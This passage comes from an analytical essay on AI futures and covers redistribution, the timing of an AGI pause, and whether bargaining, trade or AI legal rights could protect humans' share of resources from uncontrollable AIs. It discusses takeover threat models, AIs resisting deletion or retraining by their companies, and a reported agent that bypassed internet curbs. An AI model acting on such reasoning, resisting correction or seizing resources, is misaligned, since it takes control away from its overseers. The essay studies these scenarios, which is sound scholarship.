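This argument is strong while most people still live on wages. It loses its force in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe, where there is hardly any wage income left to lose. In that economy, technology fixes the return on capital, so the return cannot rise to compensate investors for the tax, and the tax slows growth instead. People without capital would be far better off with a share of a slower-growing economy than with no income.

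Humanity would also lose very little of the endowment to the slower growth. In a standard simple model, wealth that earns 20% a year grows by 17% a year if savers need 3% as a reward for waiting. A 50% tax on the return cuts that growth to 7%. An economy would then take about 410 years to grow a trillionfold, instead of about 180. If space settlement began 230 years later, humanity would lose one part in 24 million of the reachable universe, on Ord's figures. The inputs to the growth calculation are assumed.

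### Shared ownership and basic income

Growiec and colleagues use their model of machines and instructions to compare taxes on capital with other proposals, including universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and universal basic capital. Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in the capital. For example, large companies could transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal shares to every citizen. People could not sell these shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

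The table gives results for an economy in which AI performs every essential task and remains aligned with humans. In each row after the first, the government pays out the revenue as a basic income.

| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital or computing hardware | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computing hardware and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
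| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Lower, but less reliably |
| Tax on the use of AI models (token tax) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If nearly all income goes to the owners of hardware, a policy can redistribute much of it only by reaching them. A tax on each use of an AI model may raise useful amounts at first, while a few companies own the best models, but it raises less as software's share of income falls. A basic income would need to rise with total capital income, because a payment fixed in dollars would soon be trivial in a fast-growing economy.

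Growiec and colleagues conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of capital, or at the income from it, will be effective, although their table shows that taxes on land and consumption also reduce income inequality somewhat. Trammell and Patel dismiss land and resource taxes as too small because those taxes cannot raise more than resources earn, now about 5% of income. But if resources eventually earn nearly all income, as Trammell and Patel also expect, a tax on stars and energy would become the most important tax.

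The model also assumes that inequality within each type of property stays constant unless a policy changes it. If thrifty families keep getting richer relative to others, as Trammell and Patel predict, a flat tax will not limit inequality for long. Universal basic capital would have to include a large and lasting share of all capital, including machines that companies build later. Growiec and colleagues exclude the case in which AI itself owns capital, since redistribution among humans can do little about that.

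In 2025, Bostrom proposed another way to widen ownership, called Open Global Investment. As Trammell and Patel describe it, the leading AI countries would merge their most advanced projects into a few huge companies, or even one. Anyone could buy shares, and governments would regulate the companies much as they regulate water or electricity suppliers. Small investors could then earn the same returns as large ones. But they would still need money to invest, so the plan would do little for the 42% of Americans who own no shares. It also would not stop thrifty owners from growing richer than the rest. Combined with universal basic capital, it would give people a stake in the companies that mattered most.

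The state could also own all the capital and divide the proceeds equally. Trammell and Patel observe that this would not require central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete on the state's behalf. State ownership would remove inequality among private owners but give enormous power to whoever controlled the state.

Dividing ownership early has another advantage over taxes, because no government on Earth could collect regular payments from a galaxy five billion light-years away, and sending energy back to Earth would waste most of it. If people want the galaxies shared widely, they will probably need to settle who owns them before the first spacecraft leave.

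### What the owners would do with the universe

Humans could keep all the resources and still use them badly. For example, the controllers of an obedient superintelligence might offer everyone on Earth a superb life for a billion years, on condition that nobody ever used anything outside the solar system. Many people would accept at once, because it would be so much better than life today, and the AI would not object. Yet they would be using only about 10⁻²⁰ of the resources available to them.

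This is one route to the disappointing future that MacAskill warns about. A great future requires humans both to control AI and to give it good instructions. Suppose, for example, that there is an 80% chance that humans build superintelligence and keep control of it, and a 10% chance that they then use most of the universe well. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of a great future. Making control certain would raise that only to 10%, while doubling the chance of good use would raise it to 16%.

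People with good intentions could still give AI bad instructions. A government might write permanent rules for its AI before anyone had thought much about distant galaxies. Several governments might fail to agree and leave a poor default in place. Governments that each controlled powerful AI could also threaten one another and misjudge how far a rival would go. Most voters and politicians have ordinary aims such as health, security and prosperity, so there is little political pressure to plan for the other 99.99% of the universe.

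A modest first choice would do little damage if people could change it later, because even a delay of thousands of years would lose very little of the reachable universe. People who think seriously about the distant future tend to favour expanding into space, and they might persuade others during the delay. The danger comes mainly from instructions that nobody can reverse. The safest early use of a controlled superintelligence might therefore be to prevent irreversible decisions, including seizures of power, while people worked out what they wanted.

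The people who stayed in the solar system have lost almost nothing if extra resources add little value beyond some point. If value instead grows in proportion to resources, they have lost nearly everything, and a takeover by an AI that filled the galaxies with something worthwhile might even have been better.

The number of owners also matters. If one person in ten would use distant galaxies well, a single owner picked at random would have a 90% chance of wasting them all. If ten billion people owned two galaxies each, about a tenth of the galaxies would almost certainly go to good uses. The fraction could be higher, because people who wanted only a comfortable life might sell their galaxies cheaply to people who had plans for them.

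In Trammell and Patel's forecast, the owners who spend as little as possible end up with the most wealth. While they keep reinvesting nearly everything, humans control the resources but get little benefit from them. Trammell and Patel also expect families to put more of their wealth in trusts that heirs cannot easily spend, and they expect slow-spending charitable foundations to receive a growing share of income. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

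Wealth that an AI manages under a charter falls outside the human-controlled share if the founders have died and nobody alive can change the terms, even though the AI is perfectly obedient. A charter written this century to support a single university could eventually determine what happens to whole galaxies.

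## The view that slower development would leave humanity more

Supporters of slower development think more time would improve humanity's chances of building a superintelligence it can control, or one with the right goals. Since a delay loses so few galaxies, even a small improvement could justify a long wait.

### The break-even for delay

Let P be the chance that humans keep a large share of the cosmic endowment if development goes ahead at full speed, and let P′ be the chance after a delay of T years. If each year of delay loses a fraction c of the resources, the delay increases the expected human share when:

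P′ × (1 − cT) > P

When cT is small, this is almost the same as requiring P′/P to exceed 1 + cT. As an illustration, round Ord's yearly loss up to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and assume a delay of 50 years:

cT = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 50 = 10⁻⁸

The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than one part in 100 million. For example, a chance of 50% would only need to rise above 50.0000005%. A rise from 50% to 51% would justify waiting about 100 million years.

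A small improvement in the odds is enough to justify a delay, but a delay that made the odds even slightly worse would reduce the expected share. The calculation therefore answers only the objection that waiting wastes galaxies. The case for delay also requires that people use the time to improve alignment or the institutions that govern AI, that no other disaster ruins humanity's prospects in the meantime, and that someone can enforce the pause and later end it.

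### Withholding autonomous superintelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes developing AI but not AGI, which he defines as AI that acts independently, works across many fields, and thinks at least as well as the most capable humans. He wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three properties, and especially superintelligence.

Companies could still build what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the properties. A system might be very good at designing drugs but useless at anything else, or have broad knowledge but act only under human supervision. He thinks such tools could provide the medical and scientific advances people hope to get from AGI.

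He recommends four measures:

- **Accounting:** developers would report how much computation they use to train and run AI systems.
- **Caps:** governments would limit both amounts, partly through security features in the chips. A cap on training limits how capable a system becomes, and a cap on operation limits how fast it works.
- **Liability:** developers of systems with all three properties would pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless. Safer designs would be exempt.
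- **Tiered rules:** the most dangerous systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone developed them.

Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these limits through the supply chain.

His main concern is the human-controlled share. He thinks people could not control a superhuman AI even if they solved the technical problem of alignment. The AI might treat them well, but it would control the future. Someone who cares only about the human-benefiting share has less reason to accept his plan, unless they also doubt that the AI's goals would be right.

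Aguirre would let humanity as a whole decide to build more independent systems once it had the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely, rather than insist on a permanent ban.

### Other disasters during the wait

A superintelligence could defend people against engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and hostile AI systems, so a long pause also prolongs their exposure to those dangers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the "state risk" of living in a vulnerable world against the "transition risk" of the step that would end the vulnerability.

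We can add state risk to the break-even condition by letting h be the yearly chance that some other disaster makes humanity lose its large share. The delay is then worthwhile when P′/P exceeds e^((c+h)T). The table assumes a 50-year delay and a starting chance of 50%.

| Yearly chance of another disaster (assumed) | Chance of a large share needed after 50 years |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0000005% |
| 0.01% | 50.3% |
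| 0.1% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 82.4% |

If the risk from other disasters is 0.1% a year, it is five million times the yearly loss of galaxies, so that loss hardly matters. To be worthwhile, a 50-year pause would need to raise the chance of success by only a few percentage points, but it would need to raise it far more if the risk were 1% a year.

The risk might also change during the pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that if AI systems just short of AGI change global death rates much at all, they will make the world more dangerous. They could help more people make biological weapons or set off a major war. A pause at that point would be riskier per year than one today.

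### Bostrom's count of lives now at risk

Bostrom instead takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting the remaining years of life of people already alive. He leaves out future generations, and also digital minds, aliens and other matters that he thinks would obscure the basic trade-off. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

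His simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

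(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The result depends on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve life. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be 33%. If life afterwards were also twice as good, that limit would rise to 67%.

People might instead wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that the risk falls at a continuous rate r. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but people also have a 2.5% chance of dying before it happens. Writing m₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after it (1/1,400), Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

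(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. Risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and rate of decline, including this one.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
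| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31, but its own formula gives 31, so the printed figure is probably a mistake.

Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, people soon have most of the benefit, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths. Delays are longest when initial risk is high and progress is slow but still worth having.

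### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. First, he values each future year of life 3% less than the year before it, which reduces the attraction of living for centuries. Second, he assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. Third, he takes into account that most people would value an extra decade more if they expected to live for 30 years than if they expected to live for 1,390.

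For this last step, he raises total discounted life-years to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Doubling someone's remaining life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, as most people probably would.

The next table follows a 50% initial risk through the versions, each of which keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

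| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Diminishing returns | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The changes make little difference when risk falls by at least 10% a year. At 1% a year, they shift the answer between launching now and waiting almost 30 years, so anyone who expects slow progress should put little trust in a particular date. Even in the last version, people who start with a 50% risk and reduce it by 10% a year would launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

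The best launch date also varies between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work.

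In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in ten years, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. After it arrives, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and then much more slowly. The first 1.3 years of a pause therefore remove almost half the risk, and the next five remove less than a quarter of what is left. If the risk of launching today were 50%, the best pause would be 1.3 years.

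If people could also bring AGI forward in the same scenario, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the whole ten years, build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Given the model's inputs, it raises the risk at launch from about 16% to 26%, but far fewer people die while waiting.

Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows how risky the system is. Researchers test it repeatedly, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best plan is then to follow a rule for responding to the results instead of setting a fixed date. He says tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

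### Why the two calculations disagree

Both calculations balance safer AI against something lost each year, and they differ mainly in the size of that loss. Bostrom counts the 2.5% of living people who die each year, while someone who cares about the long-run share would count the galaxies that move out of reach plus the chance of another disaster. If L is the sum of those last two losses, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to L/(L + r), which is almost Bostrom's formula with a different number.

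The table applies both formulas to an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year. In the last three rows, "risk" means the chance that the launch causes humans to lose their large share.

| What people want to protect | Yearly loss | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Long-run share, with other disasters at 1% a year | 1% | 17 years | 9% |
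| Long-run share, with other disasters at 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Long-run share, with no other disasters | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 184 years | 2 in a billion |

The advice to hurry towards AGI changes in the same way. In the ten-year scenario, skipping the wait lowers the chance of a safe launch from 84% to 74%. This reduces the long-run share humanity can expect to keep, unless the chance of other disasters is more than about 1.3% a year.

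Each measure leaves out something that most people care about. The break-even doesn't count individual deaths as long as humanity continues, though at Bostrom's death rate about 71% of the people now alive would die during a 50-year pause. Bostrom's measure doesn't count who gets the universe. If a misaligned AI took every galaxy but gave people 1,400 healthy years on Earth, his model would count that as a complete success, while Nesov would call it permanent disempowerment. Bostrom notes that, on his assumptions, even a 100% chance of misalignment could be tolerable, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

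Most people probably want some of both. Suppose someone scores each aim as a fraction of its maximum, and no other disasters occur. If they weight the two aims equally, the best delay is about 17 years. If they give the long-run share only a tenth of the weight, the best delay is about ten years, hardly longer than if they ignored that share entirely.

Bostrom accepts that an impersonal perspective, which also counts people who might exist in the future, can give a different answer. In a footnote, he recalls his conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing existential risk can justify very long delays from this perspective. He leaves a new analysis of it for later work.

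### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for counting only existing people, especially since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to the far future. He also thinks Bostrom's model replaces what people want with a measure of their well-being. He expects that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

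Jan Kulveit argued similarly in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, whether or not they will be there to see it. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis. He said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but saw it as one part of a more plausible, complex view.

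Another critic said that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already spend far more on their current citizens than on future ones. The critic accepted this but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding human extinction. A participant closer to Bostrom's side cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

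Kulveit's objection is hard to avoid because it holds even if only existing people matter. If those people want humanity to have a future, a launch that ends it harms them in a way that life-years don't measure. But the evidence about budgets and birth rates also matters, because a small weight on the long-run share would add only about a year to the delay in the illustration above.

One reader objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader thought almost everyone would find the certain killing horrible, and that the 97% chance of extinction is worse because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and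 that this does not make a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people chosen at random may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom told forum critics that his analysis could inform a decision no matter who makes it, much as the odds inform a patient deciding on surgery. A long pause could require consent too, because people close to death might want an earlier launch.

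Häggström expects Bostrom to fall back on his disclaimers if anyone challenges the paper's bolder claims. Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he conceded in the discussion that people may quote it as if it did.

Other readers asked why Bostrom had not given more attention to anti-ageing medicine, or to preserving people's brains for later revival. He agreed that progress in either would lengthen the best delay. In his model, if AGI is available now and the initial risk is 50%, the best delay rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 without superintelligence. If Aguirre's Tool AI could produce such medicine, far fewer people would die while waiting for safer AI, and much of the disagreement would disappear.

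### Who could enforce a pause

A pause can make the odds worse, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends, or becomes possible on ordinary computers that nobody can monitor. That last possibility is a serious problem for Aguirre's caps, which only work if dangerous systems need a lot of specialised hardware.

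Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that any current lead is only a few months. A government could impose a longer pause within its own borders, perhaps with an exception for the military. An international ban could last longest and cover the most developers, but strict enforcement might lead towards a global totalitarian system or prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence.

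A permanent pause would lose humanity far more than a few galaxies, though humans might still settle part of the universe without superintelligence. Suppose that a permanent pause would leave humans no large share of the future, and that any pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If humans would have a 50% chance of a large share without a pause, their chance after a pause that ends would have to be about 52.6% for the pause to break even. Being able to end a pause is therefore almost as important as being able to enforce it.

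Nesov suggests that early AGIs might hold back superintelligence, and they could be much better than governments at enforcing a pause. But the delay would then protect the AGIs' share of the future, and humans would get only what the AGIs chose to give them.

In 2026, some AI company leaders began to call for a slower pace. Häggström had criticised an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for insisting that companies had to keep advancing AI's capabilities. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step alone and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promised to match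 it. NDTV (2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned earlier that month with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that OpenAI had later paused other training, and any use of tools, for its most capable models. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press (2026) described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and OpenAI's pause applies only to OpenAI, so neither obliges a competitor to slow down.

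## Whether trade, bargaining or property law can protect a human share

The forecasts so far for AIs beyond human control depend on how much the AIs would care about people, but other arguments don't require them to care at all. Strong people often leave weaker ones their property because they would lose too much in a fight or gain more from trade than from robbery. If the same were true of uncontrollable AIs, humans might keep part of the cosmic endowment even if nobody solved the alignment problem.

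### The most that humans could demand

Suppose an AI is certain it could remove humanity and take everything, but would lose a fraction C of all resources in the fight. It would accept a settlement that left humans less than C and refuse one that left them more, because it would then keep more by fighting. Humans would accept almost any settlement, since they would get nothing from a fight. The human share would therefore be between zero and C. If the two sides equally split the resources saved by not fighting, humans would get half of C.

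We can estimate C by supposing that human resistance would only delay the AI's expansion. The table uses Ord's figures and divides the stars among ten billion people, assuming 100 billion stars in each galaxy.

| Delay that humans could cause | Largest possible human share | Galaxies | Stars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.27 | 2.7 |
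| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 | 32 |

A credible threat to delay the AI by a month could be enough to meet Nesov's test of one star per person, but a threat to delay it by a day would not.

Humans could demand more while the AI was still unsure of winning. If the AI would win a fight with probability p, it can expect p − C from fighting, so it would accept any human share up to (1 − p) + C. The inputs in the next table are assumed, except for the delay in the last row.

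| AI's chance of winning | Cost of the fight to the AI | Largest possible human share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 1% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 100% | One month's delay | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Humans therefore have the most bargaining power early, but an early agreement protects their share only if it lasts. An AI that accepted a 60% human share when it had an even chance of winning a conflict would have a strong reason to renegotiate once it was almost sure to win. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem.

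The commitment problem could also start a fight that neither side wants. If humans had even odds of winning a fight now and also lost 10% to the fighting, they could expect 40%, compared with at most 0.11% from a later settlement. They would have a strong reason to shut the AI down while they still could, and the AI would have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, compare this to the Thucydides trap, in which a strong country attacks a rising rival before the rival can overtake it. A lasting settlement would need outside enforcement, or benefits that either side would lose by breaking it.

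### Whether an AI would trade or steal

Trade could provide such benefits. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In his example, it needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy the zinc from its human owners or steal it.

If governments can punish theft and the AI believes they will, it will buy the zinc rather than steal it. Humans will punish the AI only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. Thompson then removes humanity's protections from the example one at a time.

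He first supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so a patient AI takes less than it could in order to keep them from leaving.

If there are no rivals, people have nowhere to go. The AI can still tax them lightly enough that they keep producing, which brings it T in every period. If it takes everything instead, it gets a larger amount, S, in the first period. But people then produce much less, so it gets only a small amount, s, in each later period. Let δ be how much the AI values the next period relative to the present one. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when:

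T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose theft brings the AI 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxation always brings 40. The AI will tax people if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson concludes that a patient AI would govern like a self-interested autocrat. It might accept fixed limits on its own power, because people who feel secure produce more for it to tax. He extends the argument to slavery, where the AI would give enslaved people food and healthcare if these raised output.

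Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could keep backup copies of itself and so would have no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed building AIs that care only about the short term, hoping they would seek less power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a powerful AI with no interest in the future would have less reason to hold back.

Finally, he considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. Humans could then produce just enough to live on, leaving little to steal. An AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance, and it would do so if it were patient enough to prefer waiting for delivery to ignoring humans. If prompt delivery is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 8, it must value later delivery at least 80% as much as prompt delivery.

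On this account, the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is short-sighted.

### A superintelligence that needs no workers

Thompson's protections depend on the AI wanting what humans produce. A superintelligence that could replace all human labour would probably meet the first condition, because no government could punish it. It might have rivals, but they would have no economic reason to compete for people whose work they did not need. The second condition could therefore hold in practice even if people were free to move.

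The AI would probably not be short-sighted, so the third condition would fail, but its patience would no longer protect anyone. Thompson gives s a low value because he expects production to fall after the AI takes everything. If machines could run the farms, mines and power stations better than people, s could be higher than T. Taking everything would then bring the AI more in the first period and in every later one. In the numerical example, raising s from 10 to 40 makes theft better for any δ below one. A more patient AI would have a stronger reason to take everything, because it would care more about the extra output in later periods.

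People could not protect themselves by refusing to produce, since the AI would not need their output. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and argues that it would have little reason to steal. If its industry harmed people, they might pay it to do less damage. But it's hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

Thompson thinks human work would stay valuable mainly because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could spend an hour mining 100 tonnes of zinc or doing engineering worth 1,000 tonnes. A person can mine only one tonne an hour, but the AI still does better by doing the engineering and buying its zinc from people. Salib and Goldstein also expect comparative advantage to keep trade worthwhile long after AIs surpass people at every task.

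The argument shows that people could find something to sell, but not that they could earn enough to live on. It also assumes that the AI's time is scarce and that it lets people keep what they need to work. Newberry estimates that the power a human body uses could run five digital minds. An AI that could freely take that energy would leave it to a person only if the person's work were worth more to it than the work of five such minds. Keeping a human worker also takes land to grow food.

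Trade could break down even if nobody stole anything. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which a fixed amount of money circulates forever. Each agent divides its spending between its own products and other agents' products to maximize its long-run average benefit.

With two agents, they find that trade can last only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose each spends all its money on the other's products and gets a benefit of b per dollar. Each holds half the money, so each gets b/2. If one switches entirely to its own products, which give it a benefit of a per dollar, it still receives the other's money but sends none back, so it eventually holds all the money and gets a. It will therefore keep trading only if b/2 is at least a.

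The researchers then consider two powerful AIs and two humans, and assume that the AIs' products give every buyer more benefit per dollar than the humans' do. The AIs never buy from the humans, because they can get more for their money from themselves or each other. The humans then stop buying from the AIs, because any money they spent would never come back. In every equilibrium, the AIs provide no benefit to the humans.

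This result assumes fixed prices. In an ordinary market, human sellers could cut their prices until an AI found something worth buying, which is how comparative advantage works in practice. The model is more useful as a warning that people with nothing to sell to AIs would not automatically share in the gains from AIs' great productivity.

The humans in this model can still trade with each other and keep their property. Neither model covers the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an AI has no use for human workers but wants the land and materials that keep them alive.

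### Whether AIs would respect human property

AIs might leave human property alone to protect their own. If there were many AIs with different goals, they would probably want reliable laws so they could trade and invest without constant fighting. An AI that saw others take everything from humans might fear that it would be next. Older AIs would have particular reason to worry, since newer models would soon make them obsolete.

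People already respect the property of many who can no longer work. Younger workers could outvote or overpower pensioners but don't usually take their savings, partly because the workers expect to grow old themselves. Humans could likewise live on investments and pensions in an economy run by AIs. They would not need to be useful or strong, as long as the AIs did not want to weaken the laws that protected everyone.

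However, AIs could agree to protect one another's property and exclude humans. Human societies have often excluded some groups in this way. European settlers, for example, took land from indigenous peoples while courts kept the settlers' own land titles fairly secure.

Much therefore depends on whether AIs would see excluding humans as a precedent for excluding other AIs. Humans are easy to tell apart from AIs, so AIs might all trust an agreement that took rights only from humans. They would find it harder to agree on which AIs were too weak or too old to deserve protection. But the distinction between humans and AIs could become less clear if some AIs were copies of human minds, or if humans and AIs owned companies together. An attack on human property would then threaten many AIs too.

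Fear of setting a precedent would raise the bargaining limit, because AIs would expect to lose more by removing humans. Suppose, for example, that taking humans' property had a one in a thousand chance of starting a conflict among AIs that destroyed 1% of all resources. The expected loss would be 10⁻⁵ of the total, or about 175,000 galaxies, which is far more than humans could demand by threatening to delay expansion for a year. Even a slight fear of disorder could therefore protect a share that was enormous by human standards.

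A group of AIs might also be unable to trust whoever carried out the seizure. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a "jungle" economy in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources takes everything. Gans assumes that to become that strong, the AI would have to build a second AI that specialised in gaining power. The second AI would have its own goals and could take everything from its maker, so the first AI decides not to build it.

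Nesov suggests that early AGIs might hold back superintelligence for a similar reason. But the first AI could avoid the problem by making a copy with exactly the same goals, or by learning how to align its successors. Gans also assumes that nobody can form coalitions, so his model cannot show whether AIs would agree to exclude humans.

AIs that respected property law perfectly could still take the distant galaxies, because nobody owns them yet. To keep a share, humans would have to establish claims in space while they still had the power to insist on them. Those claims would be safest if many AIs also depended on them.

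### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein think governments could make peace with AIs more likely by giving them some legal rights. Today, companies own AIs and may delete or retrain them at will. If an AI's goals overlap with its company's by 40%, the company would prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that wanted to achieve its own goals would have a reason to resist, and the police and the army would side with the company.

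They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

They argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve this. In one of their examples, humans gain 3,999 by exploiting an AI that doesn't resist, and 3,000 if the two sides leave each other alone. The AI would need 1,000 to make cooperation worthwhile, which would leave humans with 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the AI alone, so no transfer satisfies both sides. The AI would also doubt that humans would respect a right that benefited only the AI.

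Salib and Goldstein instead propose the right to make contracts. They use the example of a buyer and a seller who must each decide whether to keep a bargain.

| | Both keep the bargain | One cheats | Neither keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without enforceable contracts | 3 each | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| With enforceable contracts | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |

Without contracts, each side always does better by cheating, so no trade takes place. If the victim can sue, both sides do better by keeping the bargain. Humans might, for example, offer an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. AIs would also need the right to own what they earned and to sue people who harmed them. Corporations already have all these rights. Salib and Goldstein don't think AIs would need the vote.

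No court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the victim could not sue. Peace would instead depend on the value of the many small trades that both sides would lose by fighting. If AIs owned property, fines could also deter them from breaking the law.

Salib and Goldstein limit this argument to AIs of moderate power, which could do serious harm but would risk losing a war. They accept that stronger AIs might need nothing from humans and face no danger in attacking them. Legal rights could therefore help while humans still have bargaining power, but they would protect people later only if trade with humans stayed valuable or AIs had other reasons to keep the law.

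Rights for AIs would also mean that humans no longer owned everything. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of keeping all the resources if AIs have no rights, and an 80% chance of peace if AIs do. If humans get nothing in the remaining cases, granting rights would increase their expected share only if they kept more than 62.5% of the resources in peace. These probabilities are assumed, but the example shows why the growth of AI property matters even if nobody breaks the law.

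### Digital minds with claims of their own

Humans might also owe some of the resources to AIs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would follow if AIs had lives that mattered morally. Salib and Goldstein's proposal, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

Digital minds could need much less energy than people, think thousands of times faster and feel more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human. They think most popular theories of well-being allow for such beings. A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

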